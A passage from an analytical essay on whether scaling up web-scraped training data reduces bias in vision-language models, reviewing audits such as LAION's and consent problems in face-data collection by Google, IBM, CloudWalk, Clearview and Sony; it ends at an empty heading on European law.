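Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs raised the medium-sized model's accuracy on ImageNet from 70.3 to 71.5 per cent, and results across the standard tests as a whole did not change significantly. The gains were larger on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world. When the medium-sized model was given ten examples from each place and tested on where other photographs came from, its accuracy rose from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent. The model also matched pictures to the right captions more often in Telugu, an Indian language that accounts for less than 0.04 per cent of the web pages, with accuracy rising from 23.3 to 30.3 per cent.

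The random sampling helps to explain this pattern. Telugu makes up the same share of both datasets, but the smaller one contains about 3.6 million Telugu pairs and the larger one about 36 million. More examples help if the model had too few to learn from, but they should not correct skewed proportions. If the web has four pictures of male managers for every picture of a female one, a random sample will have about the same ratio whether it contains ten billion pairs or a hundred billion.

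### Biases that remained

The results on gender fit this explanation. When Wang and colleagues had the models label random pictures "male" or "female", the models chose "male" about 85 per cent of the time. With ten times as much data, the figure fell slightly for the medium-sized model, from 86.4 to 85.5 per cent, and rose for the largest, from 85.0 to 86.6. The models' associations between gender and jobs, such as secretary or manager, did not weaken.

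The researchers report that the larger dataset reduced differences in accuracy between groups, and this is true of world regions. For the medium-sized model, the gap in object-recognition accuracy between the best and worst regions narrowed from 4.0 to 2.8 percentage points, mostly because the model improved on pictures from Africa. The gap also narrowed for the smallest model, but that model's accuracy fell in every region except Africa.

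Differences in accuracy by income hardly changed. When the models named the objects in the Dollar Street photographs, the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households shrank by 0.9 points in both the smallest and largest models. In the medium-sized model, the gap grew from 29.8 to 30.4 points, and accuracy for the poorest households fell from 35.7 to 33.7 per cent.

Locating where a photograph comes from is also an odd measure of inclusion. A family using an app to identify a stove or a toothbrush needs the model to name the object, and the medium-sized model's overall accuracy on that task fell by about a point. A model that can locate a home from a picture of its kitchen can help someone trace the person who lives there, so critics of data capture could count part of the 5.8-point gain as a harm.

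The gains were also less clear when the researchers built the trained vision models into PaliGemma, a system that writes captions and answers questions about pictures. In one version of this test, the average score was 75.1 with the billion-pair dataset, 73.7 with 10 billion and 75.3 with 100 billion, so using a hundred times as much data raised the score by 0.2 points.

### Choosing from data already collected

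Wang and colleagues also tried rebalancing, which changes how often a model trains on examples the developer already has. They took seven languages that together made up 0.8 per cent of the data (Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Māori, Swahili and Telugu) and repeated the examples in them until each language made up 1 per cent of training. The table shows the results for the medium-sized model, in per cent.

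| Training data | Errors in the seven languages | Errors in other languages | Correct locations on Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion pairs | 77.1 | 46.8 | 35.9 |
| 10 billion, rebalanced | 72.0 | 47.5 | 34.5 |
| 100 billion pairs | 75.0 | 45.4 | 41.7 |
| 100 billion, rebalanced | 70.1 | 45.8 | 40.6 |

For the seven languages, rebalancing the smaller dataset reduced errors by 5.1 points, while collecting another 90 billion pairs reduced them by only 2.1. Even in Telugu, the model trained on the rebalanced smaller dataset matched pictures to captions slightly better than the one trained on the larger dataset without rebalancing. Doing both worked best, so the extra data had some value, but these results are hard to reconcile with the word "vital".

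The case for scale is stronger on Dollar Street, where rebalancing the languages did not help and only the larger dataset raised accuracy. The researchers did not try rebalancing by country, so it is unclear how much of that gain they could have gotten from the original 10 billion pairs.

Māori is under-represented in the web data, and it shows the limits of both rebalancing and collecting more. It made up about 0.001 per cent of the data, or roughly 100,000 of the 10 billion pairs. After rebalancing, the model trained on each of these pairs about 10,000 times and still failed to find the right picture for 96.3 per cent of Māori captions. Without rebalancing, it failed for 99.6 per cent, and increasing the dataset to 100 billion pairs did not change that figure.

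Developers can also lose variety by discarding data. To improve quality, they often remove pairs in which the text seems to fit the picture badly, commonly using CLIP, an older OpenAI model, to measure the fit. Wang and colleagues compared a random set of 5 billion English pairs with a set of the same size selected using CLIP. Training on the selected set raised accuracy on ImageNet by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy at locating Dollar Street photographs from 27.5 to 17.2 per cent, a loss larger than the gain from ten times as much data.

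However, selection made the gender labels more balanced. The model trained on the random English set split its "male" and "female" labels about 81 to 19, and the one trained on CLIP's selection split them about 64 to 36. A filter can therefore reduce one bias while removing much of the world's variety, and a developer who checks only one of these effects will misjudge the filter.

In the study's tables, after about 30 billion training examples, the medium-sized model located 35.9 per cent of the Dollar Street photographs if it had learned from a billion pairs in all languages, and 27.5 per cent if it had learned from 5 billion pairs in English. The smaller dataset presumably did better because captions in other languages come with pictures of other places. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, a 2025 survey, describes similar experiments in ordinary image recognition, in which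 careful selection improved models more than the usual formulas predict for added data.

### The LAION audits

Google did not release its 100 billion pairs, citing industry policy on proprietary assets, so outsiders can't examine who appears in them. LAION, a non-profit organisation, publishes open datasets of links to pictures on the web and their captions. Its first large dataset, LAION-400M, had about 400 million pairs, and the English part of its successor had more than 2 billion.

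In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) object to the idea that size can replace careful curation and will cover the "long tail" of uncommon examples. They ran millions of captions from two datasets, one larger than the other, through a program that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive language. The rate of such captions was nearly 12 per cent higher in the larger dataset.

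The next year, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, compared models of the same design trained on each dataset. They tested the models on photographs of 597 paid volunteers, all with neutral expressions and in identical grey T-shirts. The models classified each face as "human being" or as one of seven offensive labels, including "criminal", "suspicious person" and "gorilla". The table gives the percentage of men whom three of the designs labelled "criminal". The first two designs are small and the third is larger.

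| Design and training pairs | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, 400 million | 89.0 | 84.1 | 62.6 | 41.8 |
| ViT-B-16, 2 billion | 49.5 | 38.5 | 26.9 | 9.6 |
| ViT-B-32, 400 million | 99.5 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| ViT-B-32, 2 billion | 79.6 | 51.0 | 33.3 | 9.6 |
| ViT-L-14, 400 million | 12.4 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L-14, 2 billion | 77.4 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 28.8 |

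With more data, the larger model became far more likely to classify men as criminals, especially Black and Latino men. The smaller models became less likely to do so, but this did not always make them fairer. In ViT-B-32, the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 to 46 points because the label became much rarer for white men but only somewhat rarer for Black men.

The increase in the larger model is less dramatic than it looks. For Black men, the average probability of "criminal" rose by 63 points while that of "suspicious person" fell by 65, so probability mostly shifted from one derogatory label to another. White women fared worse by a different measure, since their probability of "human being" fell by 56 points. Small changes inside a model can produce swings this large because the test multiplies each label's similarity to the picture by 100 before converting it to a probability.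 A lead of 0.03 in similarity therefore makes one label about twenty times as likely as another.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reverse their results by changing the labels or the model. They also could not control how long each model had trained, as Wang and colleagues did. And LAION had relaxed its rules between the two datasets. It kept a pair only if CLIP gave the picture and text a high enough similarity score, and it lowered the minimum from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of weaker selection. It does refute the assumption that a larger scrape will reliably dilute prejudice. (These models are now several generations old, and their error rates are no guide to current products.)

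In a later, more detailed audit, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million pictured people, then looked for captions with words about crime. Black people appeared with such captions 51 per cent more often than their share of the whole dataset would predict and Middle Eastern people 206 per cent more often, while white people appeared 22 per cent less often.

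These associations carry over into models, at least for gender. Girrbach and colleagues took more than two thousand words for occupations and other social roles, and compared how often each word accompanied pictures of women or men with how strongly models linked it to either gender. A linear relationship between the two accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in the models' gender bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who were not white.

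Images with captions in languages other than English added little diversity to LAION-5B. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) compared about 80,000 faces from the English and non-English parts of a cleaned-up version of the dataset. White people made up 50 to 60 per cent of the faces, and both parts were mostly male. The non-English part was slightly more racially diverse but had an even larger male majority. These figures come from face-analysis programs that make more mistakes about people who are not white, and the researchers warn that an imbalance in a dataset does not translate simply into a biased model.

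Large datasets may also teach models subtler prejudices. People judge strangers' characters from their faces, and Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that the larger a CLIP model's training set, the more closely the structure of its biases resembled that of human biases. A plausible explanation is that models need a great many examples to learn subtle stereotypes, as they do to learn Telugu captions. If so, datasets large enough to teach rare cultural knowledge would also teach faint prejudices.

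### When communities want different things

All these tests assume that everyone would agree on what counts as a good result. Diaz and Madaio (2023), who worked at Google Research, dispute this in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*. Scaling laws are formulas, like the learning curves described earlier, that predict how performance improves with more data, more computing power or larger models. Diaz and Madaio argue that these formulas depend on a single measure of performance, and that a single measure becomes harder to defend as a system covers more of the world.

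They argue that the risk of a single performance score misrepresenting some communities rises with the size of the dataset. Their reasons are that a score depends on whose data the developer uses to calculate it, and that a growing dataset takes in more communities, which may want different and incompatible things from the system.

An error gap only makes sense if people agree about what an error is. Suppose a company trains a filter for abusive comments, and some users consider a certain word an insult while others use it affectionately among themselves. Whichever answer the company treats as correct, the filter will seem wrong to one group, and more comments from both groups won't resolve the disagreement. Diaz and Madaio cite research in which people from different demographic groups disagreed about what counts as hate speech, and work in India showing that fairness there involves caste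 and religion in ways that American measures don't capture.

The argument is persuasive for a comment filter but much less so for a Telugu caption, which nearly everyone wants the model to match to the right picture. The conflict also comes mainly from serving many communities at once, not from the size of the dataset. A company that trained its filter on one town's comments and sold it around the world would face the same conflict, and would have less data to help it notice. The argument does give reason to doubt that a higher average score means a system is better for everybody.

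Diaz and Madaio suggest judging a system by how well it performs for the group it serves worst, as that group defines good performance. They also favour smaller systems designed for particular communities. They admit that established ways of settling conflicts over values, such as town meetings and workshops, suit small groups and may not work for a system with users worldwide.

A similar conflict can arise between languages, even when everyone agrees on the right answers. Diaz and Madaio describe the "curse of multilinguality", in which languages compete for a language model's limited capacity, so adding languages can reduce performance in all of them. The decline tends to be largest in languages with little data. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with a limit on capacity. The extra 90 billion pairs reduced errors in the seven rare languages by 1.1 points in the smallest model,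 2.1 in the medium-sized one and 2.8 in the largest. Developers who want to include more languages may therefore need larger models as well as more text. Researchers have found ways to reduce the competition, but these require a definite list of languages and a way to measure performance in each.

A larger scrape also cannot include people who put little on the web. Diaz and Madaio mention communities that get their news by radio, people who go online only by phone and publish nothing that a web crawler can read, and speakers of languages with few written sources. Some vulnerable groups deliberately stay out of datasets because being in one could put them at risk. A developer who wants data from these people has to approach them directly, and some will refuse.

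## How the missing data have been obtained

In 2019 Google gave people $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. It was developing a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it, and two executives told colleagues they wanted a diverse sample of faces so that the software would work on all skin tones. Google hired a staffing agency, Randstad, which sent contractors to cities across the United States to collect the scans.

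The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019) repeats accounts that unnamed people who had worked on the project gave to the New York Daily News. One said that in Atlanta the contractors sought out Black homeless people because they were less likely to talk to the media. Another said that contractors in California had orders to find homeless people and students, who would probably want the gift cards. Several said that Randstad's managers urged them to rush people through the consent forms and say that the phone wasn't recording.

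Google did not confirm these details, but its executives called the tactics "very disturbing" and the company suspended the research. Google said it had told the contractors to be truthful and to obtain consent. The worker who described the Atlanta order said no Google manager was present when Randstad gave it. Randstad did not respond to the newspaper. The evidence of deception therefore comes from anonymous witnesses, whereas Google stated the fairness purpose in an email.

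Fairness was one of several motives, since Google also needed the phone to be secure and wanted to sell it to people with dark skin. An interest in skin tone explains why the contractors looked for Black people, but not why they looked for homeless people, whose faces were no more useful than those of other Black volunteers. If the witnesses are right, the contractors chose homeless people because they could be paid little and were unlikely to complain. Randstad could have met Google's request with honest forms and better pay, so the case supports the weak version of the critics' claim much better than the strong one.

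### IBM's million faces

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of measurements of about 970,000 faces in pictures that were already online. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) write that a dataset of "the face of every person in the world" would in theory solve the problem of diversity, but they reject the idea as impossible and a threat to privacy. Instead, they took a sample from 100 million pictures that Yahoo had released in 2014, when it owned the photo-sharing site Flickr.

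The sample was not balanced. The researchers had concluded that age, gender and skin colour leave out much of what makes faces differ, so anyone building a balanced dataset would first have to work out what to balance. They therefore described each face in ten ways, including the distances between its features, its symmetry and its skin colour. Other researchers could use the same measures to study how varied their own datasets were.

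Fairness appears to have been IBM's main motive. The company gave the dataset away to researchers who agreed to use it only for non-commercial research and not to identify anyone. IBM also had a commercial interest in better face analysis, but the dataset's design fits its stated purpose.

The people in the pictures got much less consideration. The photographers had published their work under Creative Commons licences, which, as Fortune's *Millions of Flickr photos were scraped to train facial recognition software* (2019) explains, let others use a picture without paying. But a photographer cannot consent on behalf of the person photographed. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) quotes Jessamyn West, who found 15 of her photographs in the dataset and complained of "mission creep", in which permission given for one purpose is used for another.

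IBM offered to remove pictures on request. According to CBS News, West had to email the company and authorise it to use her Flickr ID to find hers. A stranger in the background of someone else's photograph would first have had to discover that the picture was in the dataset.

IBM also could not easily recall the copies of the dataset it had sent out. In *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington describes a Microsoft contractor who downloaded the dataset and later could not remember where, if anywhere, he had saved it, which Microsoft could not find out either.

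Denton and colleagues supported their claim about exploitative collection by citing the NBC News report that drew attention to IBM's dataset. The dataset is a good example of researchers using people's faces without asking. But IBM did not target a marginalised group, since it sampled from Flickr's users as a whole, most of whom live in rich Western countries.

### What the lawsuits decided

Illinois requires companies to inform people and obtain a written release before collecting their biometric data, such as facial measurements. In 2020, Illinois residents whose photographs were in the dataset sued IBM and four companies they said had obtained it. One plaintiff, Tim Janecyk, had photographed people on the streets of Chicago and did not know most of their names.

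IBM argued that the law excludes photographs, but the judge was not persuaded and let most of the claims proceed, as Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reports. The parties later agreed to end that case and the one against the face-recognition company FaceFirst, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces litigation means for biometric technologies*. Microsoft and Amazon won in October 2022 because the relevant events had not taken place mainly in Illinois and neither company had used the dataset to improve its products.

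Google also won at first, in March 2024, but the residents amended their complaint. Google then settled on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) dates the news to October 2025. None of these outcomes decided whether the aim of reducing bias can justify measuring people's faces without their consent.

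The Microsoft case also suggests that the dataset was of limited use. The contractor wanted to test a face-recognition product Microsoft was considering buying, but found the pictures too low in quality and too unlike passport photographs. An intern studying how people judge whether two faces are alike gave up after about half an hour, because she needed several pictures of each person. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists two fairness studies that did use the dataset. IBM withdrew it after the backlash.

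Xiang (2024) points out in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* that other datasets of people's Flickr photographs attracted no such lawsuits. ImageNet had been available for years, as had COCO, which developers use to train models to recognise objects. COCO was still available, with faces unobscured, when she wrote. The difference is probably that IBM had measured the faces and published the measurements, which brought it closer to what the Illinois law regulates. If so, the law was harder on a company that openly studied diversity than on one that quietly trained a model on the same pictures.

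### Faces from Zimbabwe

In 2018 the government of Zimbabwe signed an agreement with CloudWalk, a face-recognition company from Guangzhou, China. Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project* reports that the agreement covered financial services, security at airports and stations, and a national database of faces. In return, CloudWalk was to receive images of Zimbabweans' faces, which would help it to recognise people with dark skin. The agreement is well documented, but it is uncertain whether CloudWalk ever received the images.

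Much of what is known comes from an interview Yao Zhiqiang, a CloudWalk research director, gave to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. According to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*, in May 2018 the company was training its software on faces it had collected itself while it waited for the government's database. An approaching election had affected progress.

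The government then appears to have reconsidered. Baker writes in *Digital ID in Zimbabwe*, a case study for the non-profit The Engine Room, that officials realised how valuable the data were and demanded a better deal, which led another Chinese company, Hikvision, to make an offer. A consultant involved in the negotiations said, "We were just giving away our data". In November 2019 there was still very little public information about the national identity system that CloudWalk was supposed to help build.

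Later accounts conflict on whether CloudWalk had obtained voters' data. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) states that the company was already harvesting the data of millions of registered voters. Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* relies on Global Voices and makes a similar claim in its headline, but its text says only that CloudWalk was "getting nearer" to having the data. Baker names two other companies, Laxton and Ipsidy, as the suppliers of the voter-registration technology, so CloudWalk would probably have needed someone to hand the data over.

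In *Capturing the Face*, Zheng traces the reports of a transfer back to Yao's interview. Global Times has since deleted the interview, which survives only in a web archive. CloudWalk has said little about the data since the interview. The US Treasury cited the deal when it imposed sanctions on the company in 2021, and Zheng's essay treats the mass collection as a fact elsewhere. But the company said in the interview that it was waiting for data, which is evidence of a plan and cannot show that the data arrived.

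Other parts of the agreement seem to have gone ahead. Zheng cites research in which people in Zimbabwe said that cameras running CloudWalk's software were being used to watch opposition politicians, civil-society leaders and citizens who posted about politics.

EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* describes better face recognition as part of CloudWalk's reason for entering Zimbabwe. The company's motive was commercial, since software that recognises dark skin is easier to sell in Africa. The government wanted infrastructure and security. Calling the exchange a fairness measure would be generous, but Zimbabweans' faces were valuable to the company because its software made more errors on dark skin.

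Zimbabweans had little opportunity to consent. Farmworkers told The Engine Room's researchers in 2019 that they did not trust the government with their data but handed it over to survive, "pushed by starvation". They were describing official registration in general, which is also how the state would have collected any face images it promised to CloudWalk.

Another Chinese company, the phone maker Transsion, brought out a camera for dark-skinned users in the same year. It had reportedly analysed several million photographs of dark-skinned Africans, though Zheng could not establish where the photographs came from. One employee said that the company photographed its own mixed-race staff because this raised no problem of consent, but it can be hard to refuse an employer. More recently, Transsion has worked with the University of Leeds to measure how different skin tones reflect light, which Zheng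 regards as a more careful approach to consent.

### Clearview's claim to accuracy

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of pictures from social media and other websites so that police could search them for a face. Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, told Wired in 2021 that enlarging the collection made the tool more accurate. The company has also said that its software has no racial bias. Clearview had built the database to identify people, and fairness was a later justification.

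The argument from size also rests on a confusion between training data and the reference set that police search. Most of Clearview's pictures belong to the reference set. A larger reference set is more likely to contain the right person, but it also contains more people who look like that person. If the software wrongly matched one comparison in a billion, a search of 3 billion pictures would return about 3 false matches, and a search of 30 billion would return about 30.

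Privacy regulators objected to the collection itself. In 2021 Canada's privacy commissioners found that Clearview had broken the law by collecting images of faces without consent, which they called mass surveillance. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €30.5 million for building an illegal database. Equal accuracy across groups would not have resolved either objection. In March 2025 an American judge approved a settlement that gives people in the database a claim to 23 per cent of the company's value, so their compensation depends on the company's success.

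### Why collecting faces ethically is hard

The obvious alternative is to collect data from well-paid volunteers who understand what they are agreeing to. Xiang supports this but calls how to do it in practice "an unsolved problem". She wants a dataset that is legal, globally diverse, as free of bias as possible, and large and realistic enough to train a leading model. Every method she considers fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

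Web scraping provides enough realistic pictures, but usually without consent, and the pictures reproduce the habits of the people who post them. For example, common datasets show women cooking far more often than men. Professional stock photographs are somewhat better, since the models may have been paid, but few models could have foreseen that their pictures would train AI. The lighting and poses in stock photographs are also unlike those of ordinary life. Computer-generated faces avoid some of the legal problems, but their makers must decide what the people and their surroundings should look like.

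Xiang thinks that commissioning new pictures is generally best, because the developer can explain the purpose and ask for pictures taken in the conditions in which the system will work. But the developer then has to recruit people under many legal systems. Some countries restrict the transfer of their residents' data abroad, and sanctions can rule out others. Companies that specialise in this work have been criticised over recruitment and working conditions, as Google's experience with Randstad illustrates.

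The pictures may not be varied enough either. People who are asked only for a photograph tend to stand or sit facing the camera, in or just outside their homes. A developer who wants other poses, lighting and backgrounds has to specify them and pay someone to check and label the results. Ethnicity is especially hard to label because countries use different categories, and participants may fear that someone will use their answers against them.

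More money would solve some of these problems, and a company that can afford to train a leading model may well have it. Xiang's employer, Sony, would also benefit if people accepted that ethical collection is difficult. But money would not remove sanctions or produce a list of ethnic groups that suits every country.

### A benchmark made with consent

A year later, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presented FHIBE, Sony's collection of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. FHIBE is the strongest evidence that diverse data can be collected without exploitation. The participants gave informed consent and received at least the local minimum wage. If they withdraw, Sony will remove their pictures. They described their own traits, such as ancestry and pronouns, so the researchers did not have to guess them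 from faces.

Developers can use FHIBE to test systems that detect people, recognise faces or answer questions about pictures. The researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and traced part of the difference to the greater variety of their hairstyles. A developer can then look for pictures with particular hairstyles instead of just more pictures of women. The terms let people use the dataset to measure and reduce bias, but not to train ordinary products.

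Fairness was clearly the motive, although Sony can also use the results. FHIBE shows that it is possible to collect varied faces on decent terms. It does not solve the problem in Xiang's essay, because it is a test set and far too small to train a leading model from scratch.

### Testing takes fewer people than training

The number of people needed to measure an error rate depends on how precise the measurement has to be, not on how many pictures the model was trained on. *Gender Shades* measured error rates with 1,270 portraits, while MS-Celeb-1M, a widely used training set of faces, has 8.2 million pictures according to Merler and colleagues' survey of datasets.

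Whether developers can afford to obtain consent depends largely on whether they need the data for testing or training. If recruiting, paying and checking each participant costs $50, a test set of 2,000 people costs $100,000 and a training set of a million people costs $50 million. Participants can also withdraw more easily from a test set. The developer can delete their pictures and recalculate the error rate, but deleting pictures from a training set does not remove what an existing model learned from them.

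Small test sets also have limits, especially for measuring rare errors. The 1,981 people in FHIBE form about 1.96 million pairs, but a subgroup of 200 people forms only 19,900. If software falsely matches one pair in 100,000, a tester comparing one picture of each person would expect 0.2 false matches in that subgroup. The tester would probably see none even if the true rate were three times as high. A police force that wants to know how often its software falsely matches two Black women would need pictures of many more Black women than FHIBE contains.

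A good test also doesn't close the gap it finds, and a developer who discovers one with FHIBE may still turn to the web for training data. Even a developer who pays volunteers for a small set of additional pictures will often use that set to adapt a general model trained on scraped pictures, so the volunteers' consent covers only the last stage of training.

### Paying for speech in Kannada

Some organisations pay for training data on better terms than a gift card. Karya, an Indian non-profit, collects speech in languages for which little digital material exists. *The Workers Behind AI Rarely See Its Rewards*, Billy Perrigo's 2023 report for Time, describes villagers in the state of Karnataka who read Kannada sentences aloud into a phone app. Kannada has tens of millions of speakers, but speech software has worked poorly for them.

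Karya paid speakers at least $5 an hour, many times the Indian minimum wage. Google's contractors had offered $5 for a face scan in California, where that buys far less than in India. Karya also treats the speakers as the owners of their recordings, so they receive the proceeds when it resells one, on top of their wages.

Inclusion was one of Karya's aims, alongside providing income to poor people. Unlike the homeless people in Atlanta, the speakers had a continuing financial interest in the data and could hope to use software that worked in their language. But a buyer that trains a model on the recordings owns the model and decides what it is for. Some communities have tried to keep a say in that decision by licensing their recordings with limits on who may use them and for what.

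## Why measuring bias calls for sensitive data

An audit can require data on each person's race, sex or disability even if it doesn't change the training data. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 500 of 10,000 reliable applicants, an error rate of 5 per cent. That rate could be the same for every racial group, or it could be 4 per cent for 9,000 white applicants and 14 per cent for 1,000 Black applicants, since 360 and 140 also add up to 500. Nobody can tell which is the case unless the lender's records include race.

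Researchers also needed each patient's race to find the fault in the hospital program that ranked patients by cost, because they found it by comparing Black and white patients with the same score.

### How many people a test needs

A standard formula gives the number of people, n, that a tester needs from each of two groups:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' true error rates. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap where there is none. The table assumes that the smaller group makes up 2 per cent of a company's customers, and that the company doesn't yet know which customers are in that group.

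| Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | People needed from each group | Customers to ask at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 | 34,000 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 | 190,000 |

If the company has 100,000 customers, 2,000 of them belong to the smaller group. To detect a gap of 5 points, it needs labels for about a third of those 2,000 people but for fewer than 1 in 100 of everyone else. Labeling more of the majority helps only a little. Even with labels for all 98,000 other customers, the company would need labels for about 400 people from the smaller group, or one in five. To detect a gap of 2 points, it would need more members of that group than it has.

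These figures count only people the error can happen to. A lender measuring how often it turns away reliable borrowers learns nothing from unreliable ones, so if half of its applicants are reliable, it has to ask twice as many people.

### What practitioners could not get

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 38 people from 26 organisations, mostly technology companies. The interviewees either tested products for bias or knew the rules on demographic data, and almost all described access to such data as a serious obstacle. Companies that gathered their own data nearly always had customers' gender and age. Few had data on race outside hiring, health care and parts of finance, and most of those without it did not test for racial bias. One interviewee at a social media company said that people asked where race was whenever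 the team presented an assessment.

Privacy law was one reason requests to collect sensitive data failed, even though four-fifths of the interviewees worked in the United States. Few interviewees thought European rules made collection impossible, but their legal teams preferred to avoid the risk. The lawyers also worried that if a test found discrimination and the company had no plan to fix it, the result would be evidence for a lawsuit. Other requests failed because the work cost too much or would not improve the metrics managers used to judge a product.

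Asking customers for the data often went badly. One interviewee in finance said that very few people answered optional surveys about their demographics. Explaining the purpose might have persuaded more people to respond, but better data could have increased the bank's liability. When a social media team asked users for more information to diversify its search results, users wanted to know what the company would then stop showing them.

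Teams therefore tested for bias on the attributes they could. One interviewee admitted that their company prioritized gender because it was not allowed to collect the other data. Combinations of attributes were even harder to test. Andrus and colleagues point out that five attributes with four options each produce 1,024 groups. At 680 people per group, a tester would need almost 700,000 people, even if they were spread evenly across the groups.

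These interviews count against the strong version of the critics' claim, that fairness is a reliable excuse for collecting data, because most of the people responsible for fairness did not find the data easy to get. Interviewees said the exceptions were companies whose biased products had already attracted public attention, which did start collecting data on a limited scale to deal with the complaint. Those cases fit the sequence the critics describe, in which a scandal leads to a diagnosis and then to more data collection.

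Andrus and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own contacts, mailing lists and LinkedIn, so the interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The companies may also have held plenty of other data about the same customers. Like the critics, a few interviewees were not confident that their own employers would keep data collected for bias tests away from other uses.

### What can go wrong

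In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) examine the risks that arise once an organisation has the data. The most obvious risk is to privacy. Most tests have to link a demographic label to a person at some stage, and someone who obtains the label can use it to discriminate. For an undocumented immigrant in the United States, exposure can lead to detention and deportation. Removing names gives limited protection because other details in the records may still identify a person.

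The label may also be wrong, or may record something other than what the test needs. Race can mean how people see themselves, which box they tick or how others see them, and these can differ for the same person. If hosts on a rental website turn guests away because of the race they appear to be, an audit based on the boxes guests ticked will miss some of the discrimination. A form with only two options for gender records some people incorrectly, so an audit that uses it can't show how they are treated as a group.

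Organisations also use data in ways people did not expect. The US government built a tool called PATTERN to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and to guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to choose which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic, although it was not designed for this. The dating app Grindr shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, and after users learned of this, far fewer of them disclosed their status.

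Collecting demographic data also poses two risks to whole communities. Calls for such data can help justify wider surveillance, and that surveillance affects people who never gave any data. US immigration authorities bought mobile phone location data to model how undocumented immigrants move, and so used data from some people's phones to help find others.

The last risk, which Balayn and Gürses also raised, is that people lose the power to say what counts as unfair, because the company that holds the labels chooses the measure. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of insurers, who used group statistics to establish the idea of "actuarial fairness", under which each person should pay for their own risk. Charging some groups more, which people might otherwise have called discrimination, then counted as fair under that definition.

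The list is a good guide to what can happen to sensitive data, but it is weaker evidence about audits. PATTERN, Grindr and the phone records all began with other purposes, so none of them shows data leaking from a test for bias. Andrus and Villeneuve do not rule out collecting demographic data, but they share Powles and Nissenbaum's concern about diversion, and think collecting it will probably make matters worse when deploying the system is the greater harm.

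Demand for information may also extend beyond group labels. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can define a fair outcome in advance for a model with thousands of uses. They want companies that supply such models to disclose whom they serve, and companies that build products on those models to disclose information about their users. They recognise that disclosure can do harm by revealing sensitive information.

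### What missing data can hide

A company that keeps no record of race can truthfully report that it has found no evidence of racial bias. Researchers call the policy of leaving out such data "fairness through unawareness", and it often fails because other data, such as postcodes, reveal much of the same information. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a cycle in which a company releases a system, people publicise an outrageous failure, and the company patches it. Less obvious discrimination can continue for years.

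Missing data did harm on a larger scale in the early months of Covid-19 in the United States. The federal health agency asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local authorities often left it out. Until the records improved, these gaps obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Missing data can also make a right unenforceable. One interviewee in finance told Andrus and colleagues that regulators did not enforce the rules against discrimination by sexual orientation, because they understood that lenders could not easily get the data.

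In another case from the interviews, a hospital model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language material about the condition. They would have missed this cause if they had deleted the language field to avoid bias. The remedy did not involve collecting more data or changing the model.

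Opponents of collecting racial data on Covid-19 argued that without a firm commitment to act, the figures would mainly help people blame disadvantaged communities for their own illnesses. This is a strong reason to decide what will happen after a test before asking anyone for a demographic label, as Andrus and colleagues recommend. The argument is weaker against testing a system that will stay in use whether or not it is tested. Interviews and small local studies can reveal some disparities without a database, but they would probably miss a gap of a few percentage points.

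### European law in December 2026

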